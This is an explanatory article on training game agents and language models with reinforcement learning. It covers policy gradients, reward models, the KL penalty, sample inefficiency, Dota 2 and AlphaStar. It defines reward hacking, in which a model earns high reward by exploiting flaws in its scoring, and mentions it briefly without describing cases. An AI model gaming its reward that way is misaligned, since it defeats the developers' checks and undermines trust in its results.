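# Reward hacking and sample inefficiency as limits on training language models with reinforcement learning

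## How does reinforcement learning train a game player and a language model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, a rule scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. For decades, researchers developed the method mostly on games and on control problems such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. By 2019, a team at OpenAI was applying it to language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and coding agents. It has been a standard part of training these models since OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in 2022. Researchers have found the same two weaknesses in language models that they knew from games. Training takes very many attempts, and systems learn to exploit errors in the scoring.

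### Policy, action, episode, reward

In a strategy game, the *policy* is the rule that chooses the next move from the current position. In modern systems, it is a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), that gives each possible move a probability. Each move is an *action*, and a game played to the end is an *episode*. The *reward* is the number that training tries to increase, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This reward is sparse because it comes only at the end of the game. Other tasks give feedback at every step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the textbook example of balancing a pole on a cart. The policy pushes the cart left or right and earns a reward of 1 for each time step in which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on its track.

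The same four terms apply easily to a language model, which writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy as the model itself, the position as the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action as the next token. The episode, also called a rollout, is the whole answer, up to a special token that ends it or a limit on length. The model has many actions to choose from, about 128,000 tokens at each step for Meta's Llama 3, but the rules are trivial because the next position is just the old one with the new token added. Within a single answer, the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling, whereas a game player may also face an opponent's moves or rolls of the dice. The reward is usually zero for every token except the last, which receives a single reward for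 the whole answer.

A language model that acts as an agent, running commands and reading their results, is more like a game player than a model that only writes text, because it does not control those results.

### The policy gradient

The simplest way to turn rewards into better behaviour is the *policy gradient*. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer, π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives that answer, and R for the reward. Each update moves the weights in the direction

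(R − b) × ∇ log π(y|x)

averaged over a batch of sampled answers. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to nudge all the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest. So ∇ log π(y|x) is the nudge that makes this particular answer more probable. The number b is the *baseline*, typically an average reward. An answer that scored above the baseline becomes more probable, and one that scored below it becomes less probable.

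The formula can be derived in a few steps. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of π(y|x) times R. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the reward of any given answer, and the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore the average of R × ∇ log π(y|x) over answers drawn from the policy, which we can estimate by sampling. The estimate doesn't require a formula for the reward or an explanation of why an answer earned it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, also show why the baseline does not change this average. Probabilities sum to one, so ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own answers, and so does any constant multiplied by it. The baseline only makes the estimate less noisy.

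As a small example, a model is asked "What is 17 + 25?" and can give only two answers, 42 and 32. It gives each answer a score, then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Currently, 42 has probability 0.2 and 32 has probability 0.8. Two answers are sampled, one of each. The right answer gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0, so the baseline, which is the mean reward, is 0.5.

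- For 42, R − b is +0.5. The gradient of its log-probability is +0.8 for its own score and −0.8 for the score of 32. Multiplied by 0.5, that is +0.4 and −0.4.
- For 32, R − b is −0.5. The gradient of its log-probability is −0.2 for the score of 42 and +0.2 for its own. Multiplied by −0.5, that is +0.1 and −0.1.

Averaging the two contributions raises the score of 42 by 0.25 and lowers the score of 32 by 0.25. With a step size of 1, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.20 to 0.29. If both samples had been right, or both wrong, R − b would have been zero for each and the weights would not have changed.

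The baseline matters more when rewards are not zeros and ones. If the two answers had scored 7 and 6, then without a baseline both would get a strong push upwards, and the result would depend heavily on which one the policy happened to sample more often. A baseline of 6.5 turns the scores into +0.5 and −0.5, which gives the same update as above. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant in which the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the *other* answers to the same prompt. In this example that gives +1 and −1, so the update has the same direction but is twice as large.

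Real answers run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the single number R − b multiplies every term. A pointless detour in a correct solution therefore gets the same weight as the decisive step. Working out which actions deserved the reward is called *credit assignment*. With the basic formula, this happens only through averaging over many episodes. Because every token gets the same weight, this update is the same whether each token counts as an action or the whole answer counts as one. Ahmadian and colleagues prefer to treat the whole answer as one action, since nothing smaller receives a reward.

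Current training mostly uses elaborations of this rule. Yang and colleagues name two as dominant. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a second network that estimates a baseline at each token, and it cuts off updates that would move a token's probability too far at once. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to one prompt and uses the group's mean as the baseline, much as in the example. The added complexity may matter less for text than it did for games. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama and Pythia models on human preferences about dialogue and summaries, the plain rule with a baseline beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and PPO's cut-off applied less than 5% of the time. They suggest that a pretrained model's updates are less erratic than those of a policy trained from scratch because the pretrained model already concentrates its probability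 on a few sensible tokens. The experiments did not cover long reasoning runs, which came later.

### The stages before reinforcement learning

A game player traditionally starts from random weights, though AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to copy human games. A language model goes through two other training stages before reinforcement learning.

The first stage is *pretraining*. Training on trillions of tokens of existing text raises the log-probability the network gives to each next token. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that it might follow "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. The second stage is *imitation learning*, usually called supervised fine-tuning for language models. It applies the same next-token objective to the tokens of example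 answers but not to those of the prompts, so that the model learns to reply rather than write questions.

Reinforcement learning is the third stage of training, after pretraining and imitation, and Wang and colleagues point out that one formula covers all three. Pretraining and imitation also follow ∇ log π, but they use existing text and a constant 1 where the policy gradient has R − b. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text itself, and the multiplier R − b can be negative. The model can therefore learn from its own mistakes, which no collection of good examples contains, but it can learn only from what it happens to produce.

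The balance between the training stages has shifted. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts to learn what people prefer, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million examples in the imitation stage alone. For DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made large-scale training on checkable problems popular in 2025, reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. Its training alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. The model first imitated a set of worked solutions, then went through a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, another round of imitation on about 800,000 filtered samples, and a last round of reinforcement learning. Several 2026 recipes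 train a separate specialist for each domain, with its own imitation and reinforcement learning, and then merge the specialists into one model. Kimi K3 has nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 has more than ten.

### Where the reward comes from

Unlike a game program, text has no built-in score, so developers must supply one, which they do in two main ways.

One way to train a language model with reinforcement learning is to learn the reward from people's judgements, which is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People cannot score every episode. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 2 million episodes to train each policy, with as few as 5,000 human judgements for style tasks and 60,000 for summaries. A second network, the *reward model*, has to generalise from those judgements to all the other episodes. The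 judgements are comparisons because people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale in the team's early experiments. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

The usual reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r(x, y). Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, which makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

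P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For each pair in which a person preferred A, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If A scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If A scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, which produces a larger correction to the network. Adding the same constant to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Subtracting a baseline computed from answers to the same prompt removes that constant before the scores are used to update the policy.

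A reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. The developers want good answers, but the reward model only predicts which answer a person would pick.

The second way is an automatic check, which yields a *verifiable reward*. Lambert's example is a prompt asking for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the answer, compares it with 77 and returns 1 or 0, regardless of the reasoning. For code, the check runs the model's program against tests with known results, and some developers give partial credit for passing some of them. This works where someone can write the check. There is no answer key for how clear or helpful an explanation of opportunity cost is, so developers use a learned judgement instead. Many models now go through both kinds of training.

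### The penalty for drifting

A reward model has seen answers of the kind its training data contained, and its scores are least trustworthy far away from them. RLHF therefore adds a cost for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. With ρ for the reference policy, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ ρ)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β is a coefficient that the developers choose. In practice each sampled answer receives the adjusted reward that Ziegler and colleagues used:

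R = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

The penalty lowers an answer's reward according to how much more likely the policy is to give it than the reference model was. If the policy now gives an answer ten times as often as the reference model would, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. The penalty is much larger for an answer to which the reference model gave almost no probability, such as a string of gibberish that the reward model scores highly. Ziegler and colleagues list three purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the human judges had not been asked to assess.

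Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the original model reweighted by reward. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by exp(1/β). That is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so the choice of β largely determines how much damage an error in the reward model can do. The penalty does not correct the error itself. A large β also limits improvements that the developers want. Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the policy move further from its starting point earned more reward but produced less natural text.

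Many developers who train on automatic checks have dropped the penalty. Lambert gives two reasons: longer runs benefit from the freedom to explore, and rewards from automatic checks are less prone to *over-optimisation*, or pushing a proxy reward so far that the quality it is meant to measure declines.

### The two limits

Sample inefficiency means needing a very large number of episodes to achieve a given improvement. Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. Researchers first studied both in games and simulated control tasks, where the policy usually started from random weights and the program computed the score. A language model has already been trained on trillions of tokens of text when reinforcement learning begins, and its score comes from a network trained on people's preferences or from a check that somebody wrote.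 These differences raise the question of whether the findings from games hold for text.

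## Why does reinforcement learning need so many attempts?

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts for four main reasons. Rewards are often sparse, and when one does arrive, it is hard to tell which actions led to it. A policy also learns only from behaviour it tries, and each update relies on a noisy estimate. In addition, most methods need a constant supply of fresh episodes, because old ones come from earlier versions of the policy.

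### Sparse rewards

Suppose a task takes 20 decisions in a row, each with one right choice. The reward is 1 if all 20 are right and 0 otherwise. A policy that gets each decision right half the time succeeds with probability 0.5 to the power of 20, or on average once in 1,048,576 attempts. Until the first success, every reward equals the baseline of 0, so the weights may not change even after hundreds of thousands of attempts.

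| Chance of getting each decision right | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 |
| 60% | 27,351 |
| 70% | 1,253 |
| 80% | 87 |
| 90% | 8 |

If the policy gets each decision right 90% of the time, a batch of 64 attempts contains about eight successes, and training can make progress from the first update. The starting policy therefore matters more than the learning rule. A better rule might produce ten times as much improvement from each success, but it does not make the first success happen sooner. Starting at 60% per decision instead of 50% makes successes 38 times as frequent. This argument assumes that the decisions are independent, that there is no partial credit and that the policy learns from the reward alone.

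One remedy is to reward progress towards a solution. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, calls this a shaped reward and notes that it is often much easier to learn from, because the policy gets positive feedback before it has found a full solution. But a shaped reward can also lead the policy to learn something other than the intended goal.

### Credit assignment

Now suppose the same task gives one point for every right decision but reports only the total at the end. Every attempt then carries some information. If each decision has a 50% chance of being right, the average total is 10. Luck on the other 19 decisions typically moves the total by about 2.2 points, while any single decision changes it by only one. To find the right choice at one decision, we can compare the average total of attempts that made one choice with the average total of attempts that made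 the other. It takes about 76 attempts for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance. If each decision were scored separately, one attempt would be enough.

Episodes in video games can be much longer. Dota 2 is an online game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions in 2019, took about 20,000 steps per game. At each step it chose from 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the character.

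Discounting later rewards is a common way to simplify credit assignment, because an action then gets credit mainly for what follows soon after it. OpenAI's developers started with a horizon of one minute of game time and eventually lengthened it to 14 minutes. In a separate experiment, they continued training an already skilled version with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes instead of 3, and it won more often. A short horizon makes learning easier at first, but it does little to train the policy to prepare for later events.

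### Exploration

The policy gradient can only reinforce behaviour that the policy tries, so training has to include exploration, which means taking some actions that currently look worse than the alternatives. If the policy explores too little, it settles on the first behaviour that works, but if it explores too much, most of the episodes are useless.

Irpan describes a simulated two-legged robot that was rewarded for its forward speed and learned to move along on its back. He guesses that falling forward first earned more than standing still, and that a flip then earned slightly more than falling. By then, shuffling forward upside down was easier to discover than getting up and running. The reward itself was fine, since running properly would have earned more. In Irpan's experience, this kind of failure was much more common than reward hacking.

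The same thing happened on a larger scale in Dota 2. OpenAI's team first controlled many of the game's actions with hand-written scripts, then gradually let the policy control them. Berner and colleagues report that the policy sometimes learned very quickly never to use a new action, so it could not discover the few situations in which that action helps.

### Noisy estimates and old data

Each update is calculated from an average over sampled episodes. The error of that average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. When OpenAI's team used batches eight times as large, early training reached the same level of skill in about 40% as many updates. This saved time but used roughly three times as much data.

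Noise also makes whole training runs unreliable. Irpan trained a policy ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, changing only the random seed, and three runs failed. Researchers therefore have to repeat experiments, which further multiplies the number of attempts.

The policy gradient also needs episodes from the *current* policy, so each update makes the episodes already collected less useful. In small experiments on early training, Berner and colleagues found that learning slowed significantly when the data was about eight versions old, which amounted to a few minutes in a project that lasted months. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the policy from becoming competent. In the final system, the machines playing the game sent in data about every 30 seconds instead of waiting for the game to end.

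Some other methods make better use of old data. The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind published in 2015, estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It can improve these estimates using actions an earlier version took, so DQN stored its past play and trained on it repeatedly. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN performed far worse without this store.

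### The record in games

DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. It trained on 200 million frames per game, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) convert to about 925 hours of non-stop play in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. The human players it was compared with had about two hours to get used to each game. On the usual scale, where 0% is random play and 100% is the human score, DQN's median was 96% on the 26 games that later became a standard test.

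By 2017, agents could learn from much less play. Rainbow, a DeepMind agent that combined several improvements to DQN, matched the human median across 57 games after 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play. Irpan thought this was still a lot for games that most people pick up within minutes.

OpenAI Five needed far more practice, playing Dota 2 against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months (OpenAI, 2019). Some of this was needed because the team kept changing the network and the publisher kept changing the game during training. When the team retrained from scratch with the final settings, the new run used about a fifth of the computation, and the resulting system won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the champions.

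Even this amount of play relied on rewards that people had designed by hand. The team drew up a list of events that Dota players generally consider good or bad:

- Winning the game was worth 5 points, and destroying a defensive tower was worth between 2.25 and 4.5.
- Each unit of gold was worth 0.006 points, and a character lost 1 point when it died.
- Killing an enemy character *cost* 0.6 points, because the gold and experience from the kill already paid so much.
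- All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play. Otherwise the late game, when characters are more powerful, would have dominated training.

Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller version that was rewarded only for winning or losing. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed much more data than the version with the full list. Self-play is one likely reason it learned at all. A policy that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time, however weak it is, so successes were never as rare as in the 20-decision task, even though the reward came only once per game.

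When people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, Irpan said no, and estimated in a 2018 essay that this answer was right at least 70% of the time. Most of the successes came on problems where experience was easy to generate in almost unlimited amounts and the reward was easy to define and hard to game. Irpan thought that agents might need less data if they learned a model of their surroundings, but that such models were usually too hard to learn from images. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan had listed.

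### Agents that learn a model of the game

The usual test of sample efficiency is Atari 100k. An agent gets 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. In 2021, Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero became the first agent to beat the human median on this test. It started from random weights and used 500 times less data than DQN.

EfficientZero is based on MuZero, an earlier DeepMind agent. One network turns the screen into a list of numbers, called a state. Another predicts the next state and the reward from each action. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, and the policy learns to imitate the choices the search favoured. MuZero learned its model mainly by predicting rewards and the results of its own search, which provide too little information to learn a good model when data is scarce. With two hours of play,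 it averaged only 56% of the human score.

The most important change was an extra training signal. EfficientZero compares the state it predicted with the state it computes from the actual next screen, and adjusts its networks to reduce the difference. That gives it at least a few hundred numbers to learn from at every step, even when the reward is zero. Without this signal, its mean score fell from 194% to 88% and its median from 109% to 34%. Another change was to rerun the agent's search with the current policy to update its estimates for earlier episodes. Without that correction, the mean fell to just under 150%.

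The Dreamer series trains its policy on episodes that a learned model generates, instead of using the model to search before each move. These imagined attempts take computation, but they don't use up any of the two hours.

Several newer agents have been tested in the same way. The figures below for DreamerV3 and Simulus come from *Simulus* (2025), and those for TWISTER come from *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025). Those for BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). The trimmed mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results.

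| Agent | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Games above human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | 194% | 109% | – | 14 of 26 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 112% | – | 49% | 9 of 26 |
| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% | 105% | 12 of 26 |
| TWISTER (2025) | 162% | 77% | – | 12 of 26 |
| Simulus (2025) | 165% | – | 99% | 13 of 26 |

BBF does as well as the others without using a model of the game to plan or practise. It is based on DQN but has a much larger network, which it trains many times on the same data and partly resets at intervals to prevent overfitting. But like EfficientZero, it learns to predict its own representation of future screens. Learning from the screen as well as the score seems to matter more than having a full model of the game.

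In November 2026 Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, attacked the noise directly by averaging the estimates of five BBF networks. This raised the trimmed mean from 84% to 96%. (BBF scored lower here than in the table partly because the team trained it less intensively on each piece of data, to save computation.)

### What these gains depend on

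The mean scores overstate how well the agents play. In Breakout, EfficientZero scored 414 points against the human's 30.5, a human-normalized score of about 1,430%. That one game accounts for more than a quarter of the sum of its normalized scores across all 26 games. In Private Eye, it scored 97 points against the human's 69,571.

The choice of games also helps, because none of the 26 requires advanced exploration or memory, as Feigenbaum and colleagues point out. The test therefore largely avoids one of the four causes. Researchers working on harder Atari games still use far more data. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compares a new agent with DreamerV3 on a "challenging set" of games, using 200 million frames per game, as many as DQN had in 2015.

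The agents also use more computation to learn from less play. The five-network version of BBF takes about eight times as much computation as the original. DIAMOND, another agent that learns a model of the game, needs about six days on one graphics card to learn from two hours of play, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). The extra computation is worthwhile for a robot, whose attempts are slow and can break things, but less useful where attempts are quick and safe.

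There is little sign that what an agent learns in one game helps it in another. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes a single model that covers all the Atari games in the two-hour test. Sharing made the model smaller but did not raise its score, which was 110% of the human level, compared with 114% for STORM, an agent that learns each game separately.

Small changes to a game can lower a trained agent's score. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on altered versions of the games they were trained on, most of them easier than the originals. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops moving after it returns the ball, which hurts agents that have learned to judge the ball's height from that paddle's position. Every type of agent scored markedly lower on the altered games overall, although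 the best one stayed above expert human level on average. The 128 people in the study adapted far better after 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the original game. The agents had each trained on 200 million frames, unlike the two-hour agents in the table, so the study does not show whether learning a model of the game would have helped.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

The comparison between DQN's 925 hours and a person's two hours leaves out what the person learned beforehand. Someone who sits down to play Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall and that points are good. DQN started with random weights and had to learn even to make sense of the screen. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, more than 100 times as long as DQN played.

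This is a good reply for Atari, but it has limits. A person's experience helps with every new game, while DQN had to learn each one from nothing. The reply also doesn't explain Dota 2, where 45,000 years of play is more than a thousand times the age of any professional player. And EfficientZero matched the human median after two hours without any earlier experience, so better methods can make up for much of people's prior experience in games that need little exploration.

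If people learn quickly because of what they learned earlier, earlier learning should help a policy learn quickly too. In the 20-decision task, the policy would start with a higher chance of getting each decision right. In 2018, Irpan similarly suggested training the policy on examples first and using reinforcement learning only to refine it. DeepMind had trained the first version of AlphaGo, its Go program, this way, and later did the same with AlphaStar.

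## What did AlphaStar need besides trial and error?

AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a game in which two players gather resources, build a base, raise an army and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. In 2019 it became the first program to reach Grandmaster, the top league of human players, in the full game. DeepMind trained it with reinforcement learning, but also used nearly a million recorded human games, a penalty for departing from human play, and a population of opponents meant to find its weaknesses.

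### The size of the problem

At each step, AlphaStar's policy picks one of several hundred types of action, the units that should carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that there are about 10^26 possible choices per step. A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. Each player sees only what their own units can see. The reward comes at the end of the game and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

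The policy chooses each part of an action in turn, based on the parts already chosen, much as a language model writes token by token. This makes the choice computable, but it doesn't make good strategies easier to find. Self-play produces plenty of wins, as it did in Dota 2, but a win in a game between two weak policies can't reinforce a strategy that neither has tried.

A policy that has learned to fight with ground units is very unlikely to discover through random variation how to win with aircraft. Building aircraft and using them well takes thousands of steps, and badly flown aircraft lose to the ground army they replaced. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says a system without prior knowledge has "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

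### Learning from human games

An early result suggested that copying people would help. *StarCraft II* (2017), a paper by DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, compared policies on a small exercise in producing soldiers. A policy trained only to imitate recordings of full games did better than every policy trained by reinforcement learning on the exercise itself.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar on 971,000 replays (recordings of games) by players in the top 22%. At each moment of a replay, the network received what the player could see, and training raised the probability it gave to the action the player took. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) likens this procedure to training a language model. A second round of training, on only 16,000 games won by very strong players, raised the network's win rate against the game's built-in "elite" opponent from 87% to 96%.

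The network also received a summary of the strategy in each replay: the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and a list of what appeared over the whole game. The network learned to play in the style the summary described. In a tenth of cases the summary was blank, so the network could also play without one.

AlphaStar's policy rated above 84% of ranked human players after learning only from human replays, with no reinforcement learning. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan was surprised by even the weaker imitation policy in an early version, because a small mistake takes an imitating policy into a situation that its examples cover less well, where it makes a larger mistake, and so on. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. This is a bigger problem in StarCraft, which has thousands of decisions, than in Go, which has at most about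 250 moves. Irpan guessed that the replays included many mistakes, and therefore many examples of how to recover, because the players varied so much in skill.

### Reinforcement learning close to human play

In the next stage, policies played against one another and learned from the results with a form of policy gradient. A second network predicted the outcome of the game and served as the baseline. During training, its input also included the opponent's side of the map, which made its predictions less noisy. When Vinyals and colleagues removed that input, the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents fell from 82% to 22%.

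They also changed how the policy gets credit for its actions. The update uses the actual results after an action as long as play goes at least as well as the second network predicted. At the first action that goes worse than predicted, it uses the network's prediction instead, so a later blunder does not cancel the credit for an earlier good move. This change raised the average win rate in the same test from 73% to 82%.

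This stage used human play in two ways. Every policy received a KL penalty for moving its action probabilities away from the imitation policy's. The main policies also received extra rewards for following a strategy drawn at random from the human replays. One of these rewards depended on how many changes it would take to turn the policy's opening into the human one. Each type of extra reward applied only a quarter of the time.

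### What the human data was worth

To measure how much each use of human data contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller version of the training, with one map and one of the game's three playable races. Each run stopped after 10 billion steps. They rated the resulting programs on an Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. On this scale, a player rated 400 points above its opponent wins about 73% of games. A program that never acts has a rating of 0, the game's "very easy" opponent has 418, and its elite opponent has 603.

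| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and sampled human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, 10 billion steps of training produced a policy weaker than the very easy opponent. A policy trained by imitation alone was rated almost 800 points higher. Starting reinforcement learning from the imitation policy added only 84 points, enough to win about 55% of games against it. Adding the penalty raised the rating by another 380 points.

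So the policy had to stay near human play as well as start from it. DeepMind explains this by saying that some strategies are easier to improve than others, and that reinforcement learning concentrates on the easier ones first. The others get too little practice, so they look worse and worse until the policy abandons them. The starting weights contain many ways to play, but only the penalty preserves them. In RLHF, a KL penalty also limits the damage from errors in a learned reward. AlphaStar's reward for winning had no such errors, so its penalty served mainly to keep exploration broad.

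The experiment leaves open whether AlphaStar could have learned from scratch, because its runs were only about a twentieth as long as the full training. The size of each gain may also depend on the order in which the team added the parts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for Go, chess and shogi, learned without human games, though those games offer far fewer choices per move. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that when rewards are sparse, a better starting policy can matter more than a better learning rule. Irpan noticed the same pattern in the project's history. DeepMind took almost three years of research to beat its first professional, then about one more week of training to beat a stronger one.

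Both devices, the imitation start and the KL penalty, later became standard in RLHF.

### Why winning was not enough

The game's rules decide who wins, so the reward for winning contains no error of judgement. But DeepMind wanted a policy that could beat any opponent, and training could reward it only for beating the opponents it played.

StarCraft strategies often beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A policy that plays only against its latest version can learn paper to beat rock, scissors to beat paper, and then rock again, so it keeps winning without getting better overall. In the small-scale experiments, plain self-play reached a respectable rating of 1,519, but its win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat averaged only 46%. When half of the training games were against past versions, that win rate rose to 71% and the rating to 1,540.

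Choosing opponents at random from past versions of the policy wastes games on those it always beats. DeepMind therefore weighted each version by (1 − x)^p, where x is the policy's chance of beating it and p controls how strongly to favour hard opponents. With p at 2 and three opponents, the one the policy beats in 95% of games would get less than 1% of the matches, the one it beats in 70% would get about 20%, and the one it beats in 40% would get about 80%.

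The full system, called the league, trained three types of agent, which differed mainly in whom they played:

- *Main agents* had to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on past players from the whole league, and up to 15% on past main agents they could no longer beat and on old exploiters.
- *Main exploiters* trained only against main agents, to find their weaknesses. When they won less than 20% of games, they practised part of the time on older versions. Once they could beat all the main agents in over 70% of games, or ran out of time, they went back to the imitation policy and started again.
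- *League exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They sometimes restarted too.

An exploiter only had to expose a flaw often enough for the main agent to correct it, so it did not have to be a good player in general. Adding main exploiters to the small-scale experiment raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The team also tested the main agents against opponents from outside the league that used 17 specialised strategies, and the main agents did better against them as training went on.

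Among the league's saved players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that included only main agents. The league had more exploiters than main agents, but not nearly enough more to explain that gap. Agents trained with an exact reward had found a great many strategies that beat some opponents and lost badly to others.

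This problem differs from reward hacking, because an exploiter that wins with a surprise attack has done what the reward was meant to encourage. The problem was the choice of opponents, which covered only part of what DeepMind wanted the policy to handle.

### The scale of the training

The league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each of these 12 agents had 16,000 games running at once, and training lasted 44 days. By the end, the league contained almost 900 saved players.

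Each agent's learner, the group of processors that updated its weights, handled about 50,000 steps per second. Over 44 days, that comes to roughly 2 × 10^11 steps per agent. Vinyals and colleagues don't report this total, which is calculated from their published rate. The system used each step twice, so the number of different steps was probably closer to 10^11. At an average of 370 milliseconds between observations, those steps would amount to more than 1,000 years of play.

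An earlier announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019), reports up to 200 years of play per agent. It describes a prototype that trained for 14 days on one race and one map, so the two figures come from different runs. In an online question session, Vinyals and Silver, who led the project, said that 200 years was about 10 million games and was the maximum in the league. Vinyals (2019), in *Reporting Summary*, gives about 20 million games for the small-scale comparisons behind the ratings.

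Even with a million human games to learn from, then, AlphaStar needed far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime.

### A smaller reproduction

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Tencent tried to get results similar to AlphaStar's with much less computation. They used 309,571 replays, limited the game to one race and one map, and ran 288 graphics processors for 33 days. Their league as a whole processed data about 50 times more slowly than AlphaStar's.

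Another team first copied AlphaStar's league. Their agents kept improving, but within five days nearly all of them relied on the same five types of unit. The league also included exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agent. Exploiters that restarted from the policy learned by imitating human games could not catch up with the main agent in the time available, and training them for as many steps as DeepMind did would have taken more than ten days per attempt.

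The team made up for having less computation largely by using more human knowledge. It trained six more imitation policies, each on replays that featured a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from these. Other exploiters continued from earlier ones. The team also wrote rules for a few critical decisions, such as which building to prepare after seeing signs of enemy aircraft. That decision may come up once in thousands of steps, so a policy needs a great many games to learn it from wins and losses.

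The final system beat two players from the Master league, just below Grandmaster, losing one game out of ten. The match-up, as well as scale, contributed to the collapse in variety. Han and colleagues chose Zerg against Zerg, which offers fewer strategies than most match-ups, and they found that AlphaStar itself had used only a few types of unit in it.

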